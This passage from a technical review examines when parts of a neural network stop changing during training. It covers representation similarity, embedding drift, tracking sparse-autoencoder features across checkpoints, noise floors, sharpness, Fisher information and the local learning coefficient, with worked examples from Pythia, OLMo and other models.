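Two networks can stay equally similar while both keep changing, so the result doesn't show that each network has settled after one pass. In Pythia-160M, the similarity between seeds peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, or 3% of training, and then leveled off or fell slightly. Yet after 20% of training, models of this size had a CKA score of only about 0.5 with their own final checkpoint. The two studies used different measures and texts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plateau in similarity between seeds doesn't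 imply a plateau in similarity to the final checkpoint. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their measures might miss changes during the plateau.

Their results also depend on the choice of measure. Procrustes scores were nearly as high as those from linear regression, which also allows stretching and shearing, so rotations and reflections account for most of the difference between seeds. Matching units one to one gave lower scores, but still well above chance. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one convolutional network's activations, these scores usually fell. In ResNet-18, the highest score for any layer dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. Individual units therefore play partly similar roles in different convolutional networks, and a measure unaffected by rotation cannot detect this. Rotation made almost no difference in vision transformers.

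### Word vectors that keep moving

A language model's first activations are the vectors in its embedding table. If input layers always settled first, these vectors should be among the first parts of the model to stop changing. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked them across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B.

They measured the distance between every pair of words in a set and checked how well these distances matched human ratings of similarity in meaning, or grammatical categories such as part of speech. To limit the influence of dimensions with unusually large values, they based the distances on the rank order of each vector's entries. Ordinary distances gave nearly identical results on the tests of meaning, so these dimensions don't seem to have affected those tests much.

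In Pythia, the match with human ratings nearly reached its final level within the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. The match with grammatical categories peaked around 15% of the way through training, then settled somewhat lower. Most results for OLMo were similar, but its match with parts of speech kept rising past the point where Pythia's peaked.

The vectors kept moving well past step 20,000. Papadimitriou and Prince compared the distances between words at that step with those at the end of training. The pairs that had moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The vectors also gradually came to reflect how common each word is. Tests of meaning and grammar alone would have missed these changes, and the embedding table would have appeared settled.

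Rows of the same table also settled at very different times. The 100 most frequent words approached their final arrangement much sooner than the next 100. Per appearance, however, rare words changed more. Frequent words are often grammatical words such as "the" and "of", so the study can't separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical role.

Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 had lost all trace of their random starting arrangement by the end of training, and the rest still resembled it slightly. A rare word's early similarity to its final state can therefore be left over from initialization, and we can measure how much by comparing the final vectors with the untrained ones.

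## Tracking individual features across checkpoints

A similarity score for a whole layer can't show which of its features changed. To find individual features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

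Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature on that input, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ toward $x$ while limiting how many features are active, either by penalizing their total strength or by keeping only the $k$ strongest (a TopK autoencoder). People then work out what a feature means from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

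This procedure does not fix the order of features in the dictionary. If feature 4,012 at one checkpoint responds to the word "century", feature 4,012 in a new autoencoder at the next checkpoint may respond to closing brackets. The "century" feature may now have another number, or the new autoencoder may have split it in two or missed it. So any claim that a feature persisted depends on a rule for pairing features across checkpoints, and most such rules already assume some continuity.

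| Method | What links a feature to its counterpart | What the method can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Each autoencoder starts from the previous one | Its number in the dictionary | New features, which have to take over an old number |
| One shared dictionary (crosscoder) | Identical firing at every checkpoint | Gradual changes of meaning |
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | Similar firing, above a chosen threshold | Real persistence, when the autoencoders differ by chance |
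| One frozen dictionary | Identical direction | Changes of direction, and anything outside the dictionary |

### Starting from the previous autoencoder

SAE-Track, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains the first autoencoder from random weights and starts each later one from the previous one's weights. In their example on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens, and the later ones needed only 5 or 15 million each.

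The method relies on activations changing little from one training step to the next. If the gradient's length is at most $G$, and the activations change by at most $L$ per unit of weight change, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the activations by at most $\eta L G$. But most neighboring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is 1,000 times larger.

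Inheriting the dictionary can also make features look more continuous across checkpoints than they are in the network. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that this makes SAE-Track a poor tool for detecting new features. Xu and colleagues similarly worried that early autoencoders might fill the dictionary with simple features and leave no room for the complex ones that appear later. To test this, they ran the procedure backward, starting from the final autoencoder and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. Features formed and lined up with their final directions in much the same pattern as in the forward run.

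That is good evidence against an artifact of running forward through the checkpoints. It can't rule out an artifact that affects both directions, because either way every autoencoder starts from the one for the adjacent checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also compared the last tracked autoencoder with one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. The two had similar loss and sparsity, but they could still contain different features.

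### Meaning settles before direction

Xu and colleagues distinguish features that fire on one token, such as "century", from features that fire on a concept. One concept feature, for user authentication, fired on both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Token features existed at the first checkpoint, before any training, whereas concept features formed gradually.

A feature counted as formed once its meaning, judged by hand from the examples that activated it most strongly, stayed the same until the end of training. The cosine between each feature's direction at a given checkpoint and its final direction was mostly low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then leveled off. Features kept changing direction after they had formed, and the directions stabilized fully only late in training. Results were similar in two other sizes of Pythia, two GPT-2 models and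 several deeper layers of Pythia-410M.

A feature's direction can change during training even if the feature fires exactly as before. Suppose a layer's activations are $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, and training rotates $d_1$ and $d_2$ by 60 degrees within their plane. The new activations are $Qx = z_1 Qd_1 + z_2 Qd_2$, where $Q$ is the rotation. The feature values $z_1$ and $z_2$ are unchanged, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its original direction.

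The size of the drift is less certain, because further training of the autoencoder moves its directions even if the network doesn't change. A useful control would be to train an autoencoder on another 15 million tokens from the same checkpoint and measure how far its directions turn. As with weights, almost any gradual movement produces a rising cosine with the final state.

A feature's label can also be too broad to show that its meaning changed. At the first checkpoint, one feature in Pythia fired on "firm" both when it meant a company and when it meant resolute. By the end of training, its strongest examples were all companies. Someone who had labeled it "the word *firm*" would have concluded that it already had its final meaning at step 0.

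Xu and colleagues measured how far a feature had formed by comparing its strongest inputs with random ones. This measure gave a false reading in one small GPT-2 model because, for a period early in training, nearly all of the model's activations pointed the same way. If the activations for random inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other, the similarity for a feature's strongest inputs can be at most 0.01 higher, so every feature seems to vanish. This period also disrupted the tracking itself, so it is safer to start tracking after it ends.

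### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint $c$ has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature therefore fires with the same strength on a given input at every checkpoint. Only the direction and length of its decoder column can differ, and a short column means that the feature contributes little at that checkpoint. This design suits features that change direction but keep their meaning. If a feature's meaning gradually changes, the crosscoder can only represent that as one feature fading while another grows, so it looks as if the old feature disappeared and a new one formed.

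The dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia's unembedding matrix has a similar design. They compared it with two alternatives on Pythia-160M. Separate autoencoders for the 32 checkpoints reconstructed each one well but needed far more active features, and an autoencoder trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. The shared dictionary needs many more parameters, and its features depend on which checkpoints are included, as He and colleagues found when they left out the earliest ones.

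In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. For Pythia-1B, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer at three checkpoints, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens into training, which they chose around visible changes in accuracy or activations. The model's accuracy on the agreement test rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, and then stayed level.

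To score a feature's causal role, they start with the model's preference for the wrong verb form:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}).$$

The feature's indirect effect (IE) is the amount by which $m$ rises when its strength is set to zero. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.3 after "The women". If removing a feature makes both 0.45, $m$ rises from −0.69 to 0, so the effect is 0.69. Bayazit and colleagues approximate these effects with gradients, and then compute each checkpoint's share of the total:

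$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{|\mathrm{IE}_{1\text{B}}| + |\mathrm{IE}_{4\text{B}}| + |\mathrm{IE}_{286\text{B}}|}.$$

| Feature in Pythia-1B | Share at 1B | Share at 4B | Share at 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Multi-word nouns, mostly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
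| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Many of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. But many others mattered almost only at one of those checkpoints, so the model kept replacing features after its accuracy had leveled off. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, the most important features for different languages overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both.

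These results are a good reason not to treat a flat accuracy curve as evidence that the features have settled. They only roughly date the changes, because a feature first seen at the 286-billion-token checkpoint could have appeared soon after 4 billion tokens. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because once a model chooses the right verb, its margin over the wrong one may still grow without changing the accuracy.

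The score leaves out the overall size of the effects and their sign. Effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6 give the same shares as effects a tenth as large, which is why Bayazit and colleagues look only at features with large effects. Because the score uses absolute values, a feature that hurts by 0.2 at one checkpoint and helps by 0.2 at the next appears equally important at both, even though its role has reversed.

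### Matching separate autoencoders

Training an autoencoder from scratch at every checkpoint imposes the least continuity between checkpoints, but the features then have to be matched. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features by comparing how strongly they fire on a fixed set of text samples. The Hungarian assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and a pair counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.5. A feature's lineage is the unbroken chain of matches from the checkpoint where it first appears. The paper also uses ablations to study importance.

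Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, matched features across layers as well as checkpoints. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet and used a separate 960-feature autoencoder for each combination of layer and checkpoint they studied. The autoencoders' only input was the activations of the token used for the final classification.

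Each feature's similarity score is the higher of two rank correlations, one with its best match in the other autoencoder and one from applying the original autoencoder directly to the other activations. A feature counts as having migrated if the layer where it is easiest to detect shifts by more than one layer.

Features migrated most often early in training, and mostly toward earlier layers. In the most affected parts of the network, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most about 4% of the features from any one starting point moved deeper. A feature that seems to disappear from one layer may therefore still exist in another.

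Features in the deeper layers stabilized first, which seems to contradict the evidence that input layers settle first. But a feature counts as stable here if it stays near one layer, even if that layer's activations keep changing. Earlier layers were also trained with lower learning rates, with the rate multiplied by 0.75 for each layer further from the output. If that applies to each of the 12 blocks, the first block learned at about 4% of the last block's rate, which could have delayed it considerably.

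The threshold for detecting a feature is also lenient, at half of the feature's best similarity score outside its starting point. A feature whose best such score is only 0.2, for example, counts as present wherever it scores above 0.1. Järve and colleagues left repeated runs with different seeds to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the migration would recur.

### A frozen dictionary for reinforcement learning

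If activations change only a little, one dictionary can be used for the whole run. Du and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pooled activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They froze the autoencoder and applied it to all 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 600, so each feature kept the same direction and only its firing could change.

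Du and colleagues compared each checkpoint's active features with the base model's by dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, which they describe as roughly 28% turnover. However, the measure counts each replacement twice, once for the feature that left and once for the one that arrived. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.716 share about 83% of their features.

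Most of the change was in late layers. When each layer had its own dictionary, the largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters, while many of those that weakened responded to the content of the problem.

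The dictionary left 52% of the variance in activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The small increase suggests that the dictionary fits the later checkpoints almost as well as the base model. But the finding of small drift applies only to the part of the representation that the dictionary captures, and the main drift measurements covered only the last token of each prompt.

### How much changes when only the seed changes

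Autoencoders trained on identical activations also find partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features across seeds. If the network had stayed the same between two checkpoints and each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, a comparison like this would have made 70% of the features seem to disappear.

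This noise floor depends heavily on the set-up. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder with five seeds, and 93.3% of the features matched on average. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. A feature was counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders.

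That average combines many features that almost always reappear with a smaller group that almost never does.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | In at most 5% of other runs | In at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Training the autoencoders longer helps only up to a point. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the main set-up almost never reappeared. These unstable features fire less often than the others and affect the model's predictions less. Many respond to spelling, such as a particular string of letters.

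Together, the unstable features of one autoencoder span much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but learned different directions within it, and those features reappeared only about 25% of the time. A feature that vanishes between checkpoints may likewise have been replaced by a different description of the same information.

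The noise floor can also change during training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few features were reproducible. With autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint, turnover could therefore fall during training only because features become easier to find again, making the network appear to settle. Many features of the random model still received plausible automatic explanations, so an early feature that is easy to interpret may not be reproducible.

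### Counting births and losses

A count of features "born" or "lost" between checkpoints needs this rate as its baseline. Let $s$ be the share of features that match between two seeds at the same checkpoint, and $m$ the share that match between two checkpoints. If a fraction $\rho$ of the features really persists, and features that are gone never find a false match, then

$$m \approx \rho s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \approx \frac{m}{s}.$$

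Suppose 60% of the features at step 10,000 have a match at step 20,000. If two seeds at the same checkpoint match at a rate of 75%, the estimated persistence is $0.60/0.75 = 80\%$, which is a loss of 20%, compared with 40% without this correction. If the seeds match at only 60%, there is no evidence of any loss. The same calculation starting from the later checkpoint gives the share of features that are new.

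False matches make the estimate too high. If a missing feature is matched by chance with probability $c$, the formula becomes $\rho \approx (m-c)/(s-c)$. With $c = 0.05$, the estimate in the example falls from 80% to 79%. When features are matched by their firing patterns, shuffling the inputs of one autoencoder before matching gives a rough value for $c$.

The baseline has to use the same matching rule as the comparison between checkpoints. Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% comes from matching features by direction, which works well at a single checkpoint. Between checkpoints, a feature that turned by 60 degrees would fail their test and count as one feature lost and another gained, even if it fired on exactly the same inputs. Matching features by the inputs they fire on avoids this, but it has its own noise floor.

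Training every autoencoder with a different random seed gives a fairer baseline. If they all start from the same random weights and see the inputs in the same order, two runs at one checkpoint will be nearly identical, and the noise floor will seem to be zero.

Long lineages need a separate baseline, because one missed match breaks the chain. If every feature had an independent 75% chance of matching at each link, only 6% of lineages would last ten links, even in a network that never changed. The true figure would be higher, since about half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up almost always reappear. Researchers could measure this baseline directly by training autoencoders with different seeds on one checkpoint and running the whole chain of matches across them.

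These corrections give only totals, so they can't identify which features are new. To identify them, one can train several autoencoders at each checkpoint and count a feature as new only if it appears in nearly all of the autoencoders from the later checkpoint and none from the earlier one. A feature with a 75% chance of reappearing would be missing from one earlier autoencoder 25% of the time, but from all five only 0.1% of the time. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 16 would still be wrongly counted as new, compared with about 4,100 when using one earlier autoencoder.

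## Measuring the curvature of the loss

Researchers have to match a feature with its counterpart at another checkpoint before they can tell whether it has changed. Measuring the loss does not require this matching. At each checkpoint, they can move the weights slightly and record how much the loss rises. If the size of this rise levels off over the course of training, the loss around the weights may have stopped changing shape, but the learning rate, the batch size or the method of measurement can also make it level off.

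### Sharpness

The Hessian matrix $H$ has one entry for each pair of weights, $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$, which gives how fast the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The curvature along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top H v$. Its largest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which researchers call the sharpness.

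The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model would have $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries and take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. But the sharpness can be computed without storing the Hessian, using only products of the form $Hv$, which give the change in the gradient as the weights move along $v$. Each product takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Power iteration starts with a random $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches $v$ most along the direction of greatest curvature, so $v$ gradually turns toward that direction, and the factor by which $H$ stretches it approaches the sharpness. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same kind of product to find several large eigenvalues at once.

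Even this is difficult to measure in language models, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Fast attention software often can't compute second derivatives, and the algorithms may need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and still fail to converge. Most studies have therefore used networks with around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead take the update that the optimizer is about to make and find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which it would increase the loss. They double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed this value, then narrow the bracket by bisection. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. They call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness.

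Critical sharpness depends on both the curvature and the direction of the update. Under plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. Suppose a network has two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient has components of 1 and 10 along them. The sharpness is 100, but the critical sharpness is $(100 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 100)/101$, or about 2. If the two components became equal, the critical sharpness would jump to 50.5 with no change in curvature. Kalra and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small image classifier on full batches. The sharpness rose steadily from early on, while the critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then rose sharply.

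A small part of the model can also dominate either number. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, estimated the eigenvalues of a 150-million-parameter language model over six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often split into a group of large eigenvalues, which came mainly from the unembedding matrix, and a long tail of smaller ones. You may therefore learn little about the other layers from a plateau in the sharpness of the whole model. To measure one layer, you can restrict $v$ to that layer's weights.

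### The edge of stability

Sharpness often levels off while a network is still learning. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 190, this factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow by 10% per step. The boundary between shrinking and growing swings is at $h = 2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

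On a quadratic loss, the weight would diverge beyond this point. In a neural network, the growing swings usually carry the weights into a region with lower curvature, where the swings die down and the curvature then starts to rise again. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2021 work on full-batch training, in which sharpness rose steadily to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there while the loss continued to fall unevenly. The steady rise is called progressive sharpening, and the hovering is called the edge of stability.

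The height of such a plateau depends on the learning rate. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained image classifiers for 200,000 steps each, using ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates. At high learning rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The optimizer also affected the height.

For Adam, the relevant quantity is the sharpness after accounting for the way Adam rescales each weight's update. Kalra and colleagues calculate that the limit is

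$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay setting and $\beta_1$ the momentum setting. With the common value $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and little weight decay, this is about $38/\eta$. In their language models, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose once the learning rate started to fall. Someone who looked only at the middle stretch might have concluded that the network had settled.

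If the rescaled sharpness multiplied by the learning rate stays near 38 (or near 2 for plain gradient descent), the learning rate explains the plateau.

Small minibatches complicate this check because gradient noise can make training unstable at a lower sharpness. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that the full-batch sharpness then may not level off near $2/\eta$. An oscillating loss isn't a reliable sign of the edge of stability either, since minibatch noise alone can cause oscillations. The curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches, is a better guide because it does level off near $2/\eta$ under plain SGD.

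Meterez and colleagues tested this in their language model by varying the learning rate and batch size from saved checkpoints, using a simplified version of the loss around each one. With large batches, training was close to the ordinary edge of stability. With small and medium batches, it was close to an edge that depended mainly on noise, so a smaller batch could make training diverge at the same learning rate. A plateau in sharpness well below $2/\eta$ can therefore still result from the training settings.

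### Does pretraining make the loss sharper or flatter?

In language-model pretraining, sharpness is extremely low at initialization and jumps at the first update, according to a footnote in Zhou and colleagues' paper. Their curves begin just after that update, so they leave out the jump and start with a fall in sharpness that seems to contradict progressive sharpening.

The rising learning rate may also have caused some of the fall in sharpness, because a learning rate above the stability limit tends to push a network out of sharp regions. Zhou and colleagues measured sharpness in runs with a warmup of only 16 steps, after which the learning rate was high enough to cause spikes in the loss.

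It probably isn't the whole explanation. Lee and Lee found that sharpness fell early in training even at learning rates far too low to cause instability. At these rates, the curves for different optimizers nearly coincided when plotted against the learning rate (adjusted for momentum) multiplied by the number of steps. Runs at low learning rates therefore covered only the early part of much the same path. In 200,000 steps, a run covers 0.02 units of this path at a rate of $10^{-7}$ and 200 units at a rate of 0.001. In runs that went far enough, sharpness reached a minimum and then rose, which Lee and Lee count as progressive sharpening only if the final sharpness exceeds the initial one. These were small image classifiers trained without Adam, so the match with language models is only suggestive.

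Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell rapidly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining (about 4 trillion tokens in all) and a further 50 billion tokens of training on a more selective mix of data. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time. By the end of pretraining, it was at about 19% of its peak, so the stability limit had risen more than fivefold. That schedule would produce the later rise in sharpness, so the rise doesn't show how much the model was still learning.

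A more direct way to test whether the local shape of the loss has settled is to freeze a description of it and see how long the description stays accurate. Every 10% of the way through training, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights, trained on the approximation, and compared how much the true loss fell with how much it fell in the original run. The table gives their results for minibatches of 64 text sequences.

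| Starting point | Share of the full run for which the predicted drop stayed within 10% of the real one |
|---|---|
| 50% of training | 0.0% |
| 60% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 8.4% |

By this measure, the shape of the loss settled only late in training. The falling learning rate must have helped, because smaller steps keep the weights closer to the point where the approximation is exact.

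### Fisher information and critical learning periods

Fisher information describes how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. If $p$ is the output distribution before a small change $\delta$ and $p'$ the distribution after it, the average divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the sensitivity over all the weights. (The individual entries can also serve as importance scores.)

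Estimating the trace requires only first derivatives. For each input, you draw a label at random from the network's own output probabilities, compute the gradient of that label's log-probability, and square its length. The average over many inputs estimates the trace. Using the correct labels instead of sampled ones gives a different quantity, which depends on how badly the network fits the data as well as how sensitive it is. Averaging the gradients over a minibatch before squaring also changes the result, because the gradients can cancel out.

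The best-known use of this measure is *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2019). They trained image classifiers on defective inputs, such as blurred images, for part of training and then switched to normal ones. A defect early in training could permanently lower the final accuracy, even after long training on normal images. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm, presumably because it leaves edges and textures intact. The Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the networks were most vulnerable to defects during roughly the same period. Achille and colleagues concluded that networks form strong connections early and later lose the ability to reorganize them.

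The experiments with defective images are good evidence that some outcomes become hard to change early in training. The Fisher curve is weaker evidence, because it can fall just because the network becomes more confident. If a network chooses between two answers and gives one of them probability $p$, the Fisher information with respect to the score that decides between them is $p(1-p)$. This falls about 25-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0099, as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and that could happen while the layers are still reorganizing. A low, flat Fisher trace may therefore mean only that the network is sure of its answers on the inputs tested.

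Curvature can rise as a network forms new structure. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Angelica Chen and others in which a language model's Fisher information, a measure of curvature, spiked as its attention began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences.

### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian and the Fisher information describe the loss or the outputs only to second order, which isn't always enough. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $|w| \le \epsilon^{1/2}$, so the low-loss region is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ wide. If the loss is $w^4$, the region is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ wide and shrinks much more slowly as the tolerance $\epsilon$ is reduced. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent of $\epsilon$ in these widths, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

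| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | Width at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Width at $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | 200 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| $w^6$ | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Doesn't depend on $w$ | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

The second derivative of $w^4$ is $12w^2$, which is zero at the minimum. It is also zero there for $w^6$ and for a weight with no effect, so the Hessian can't distinguish a weight that matters a little from one that doesn't matter. The LLC can distinguish them, but it is the same for $w^2$ and $100w^2$, even though the second is 100 times steeper.

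With many weights, the width becomes a volume, which shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for different weights, its LLC is the sum of the terms' LLCs. For example, $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$. Researchers therefore often treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, similar to a count of the weights in use.

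Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator sends a random walk out from the checkpoint $w^*$. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, adds random noise, and pulls them slightly back toward $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L(w)]$ is the average loss along the walk and $t$ sets how strongly the walk favors low loss. For the loss $w^2$, a long walk without the pull toward $w^*$ visits each $w$ in proportion to $e^{-tw^2}$. The average loss is then $1/(2t)$, so the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$ the average is $1/(4t)$, which gives 1/4.

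The pull toward $w^*$ changes these values. With a pull of strength $\gamma$, the estimate for a loss of $aw^2$ becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{ta}{2ta+\gamma}.$$

With $t = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, close to the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for a language model, the estimate is 0.49 for $a = 100$, 0.15 for $a = 1$ and 0.002 for $a = 0.01$. The true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases. In practice, the estimate is closer to a count of the directions steeper than some cutoff, and it can rise because existing directions became steeper.

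### Stages in small transformers

In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, LLC plateaus at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps separate the stages of training. The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as some heads in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token, which is the first half of the circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The second half formed in the next stage. All five random seeds produced the first four stages, but in three the last stage split further. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behavior or structure in the last stage, so it was the only one where a fairly stable LLC came with any sign that the model had settled.

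They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a simpler problem. Each input contained example pairs generated by a randomly chosen linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new case. The LLC rose while the model learned to use the examples and then fell for a long time. During the fall, many of the weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs but still improved on typical ones. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains the development of similar models as a shifting tradeoff between loss and complexity.

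The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian missed three of the four stage boundaries in this model. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. A few very steep directions dominate these Hessian statistics, whereas the LLC estimate gives every sufficiently steep direction about the same weight. That difference could also explain the mismatch, which Hoogland and colleagues take as evidence that the LLC detects kinds of flatness that the Hessian can't. Comparing the LLC with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a cutoff would be fairer.

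A coefficient for the whole model can't show which parts have settled. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measured a coefficient for each attention head by restricting the random walk to that head's weights and holding all the others fixed. In the same two-layer language model, the heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Grouping the curves by shape alone recovered the types of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified from the heads' behavior. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many common phrases.

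Measuring the coefficient on different data revealed a difference between two heads that continue repeated sequences. Their coefficients were almost the same on the training data, but one was clearly higher on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn, removing this one tended to hurt performance most on punctuation and other code-like patterns. A head's coefficient could therefore stay flat on general text while the kinds of text the head works on change. The coefficient can also change because other parts of the network have changed, even if the head has not.

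### How far to trust LLC estimates

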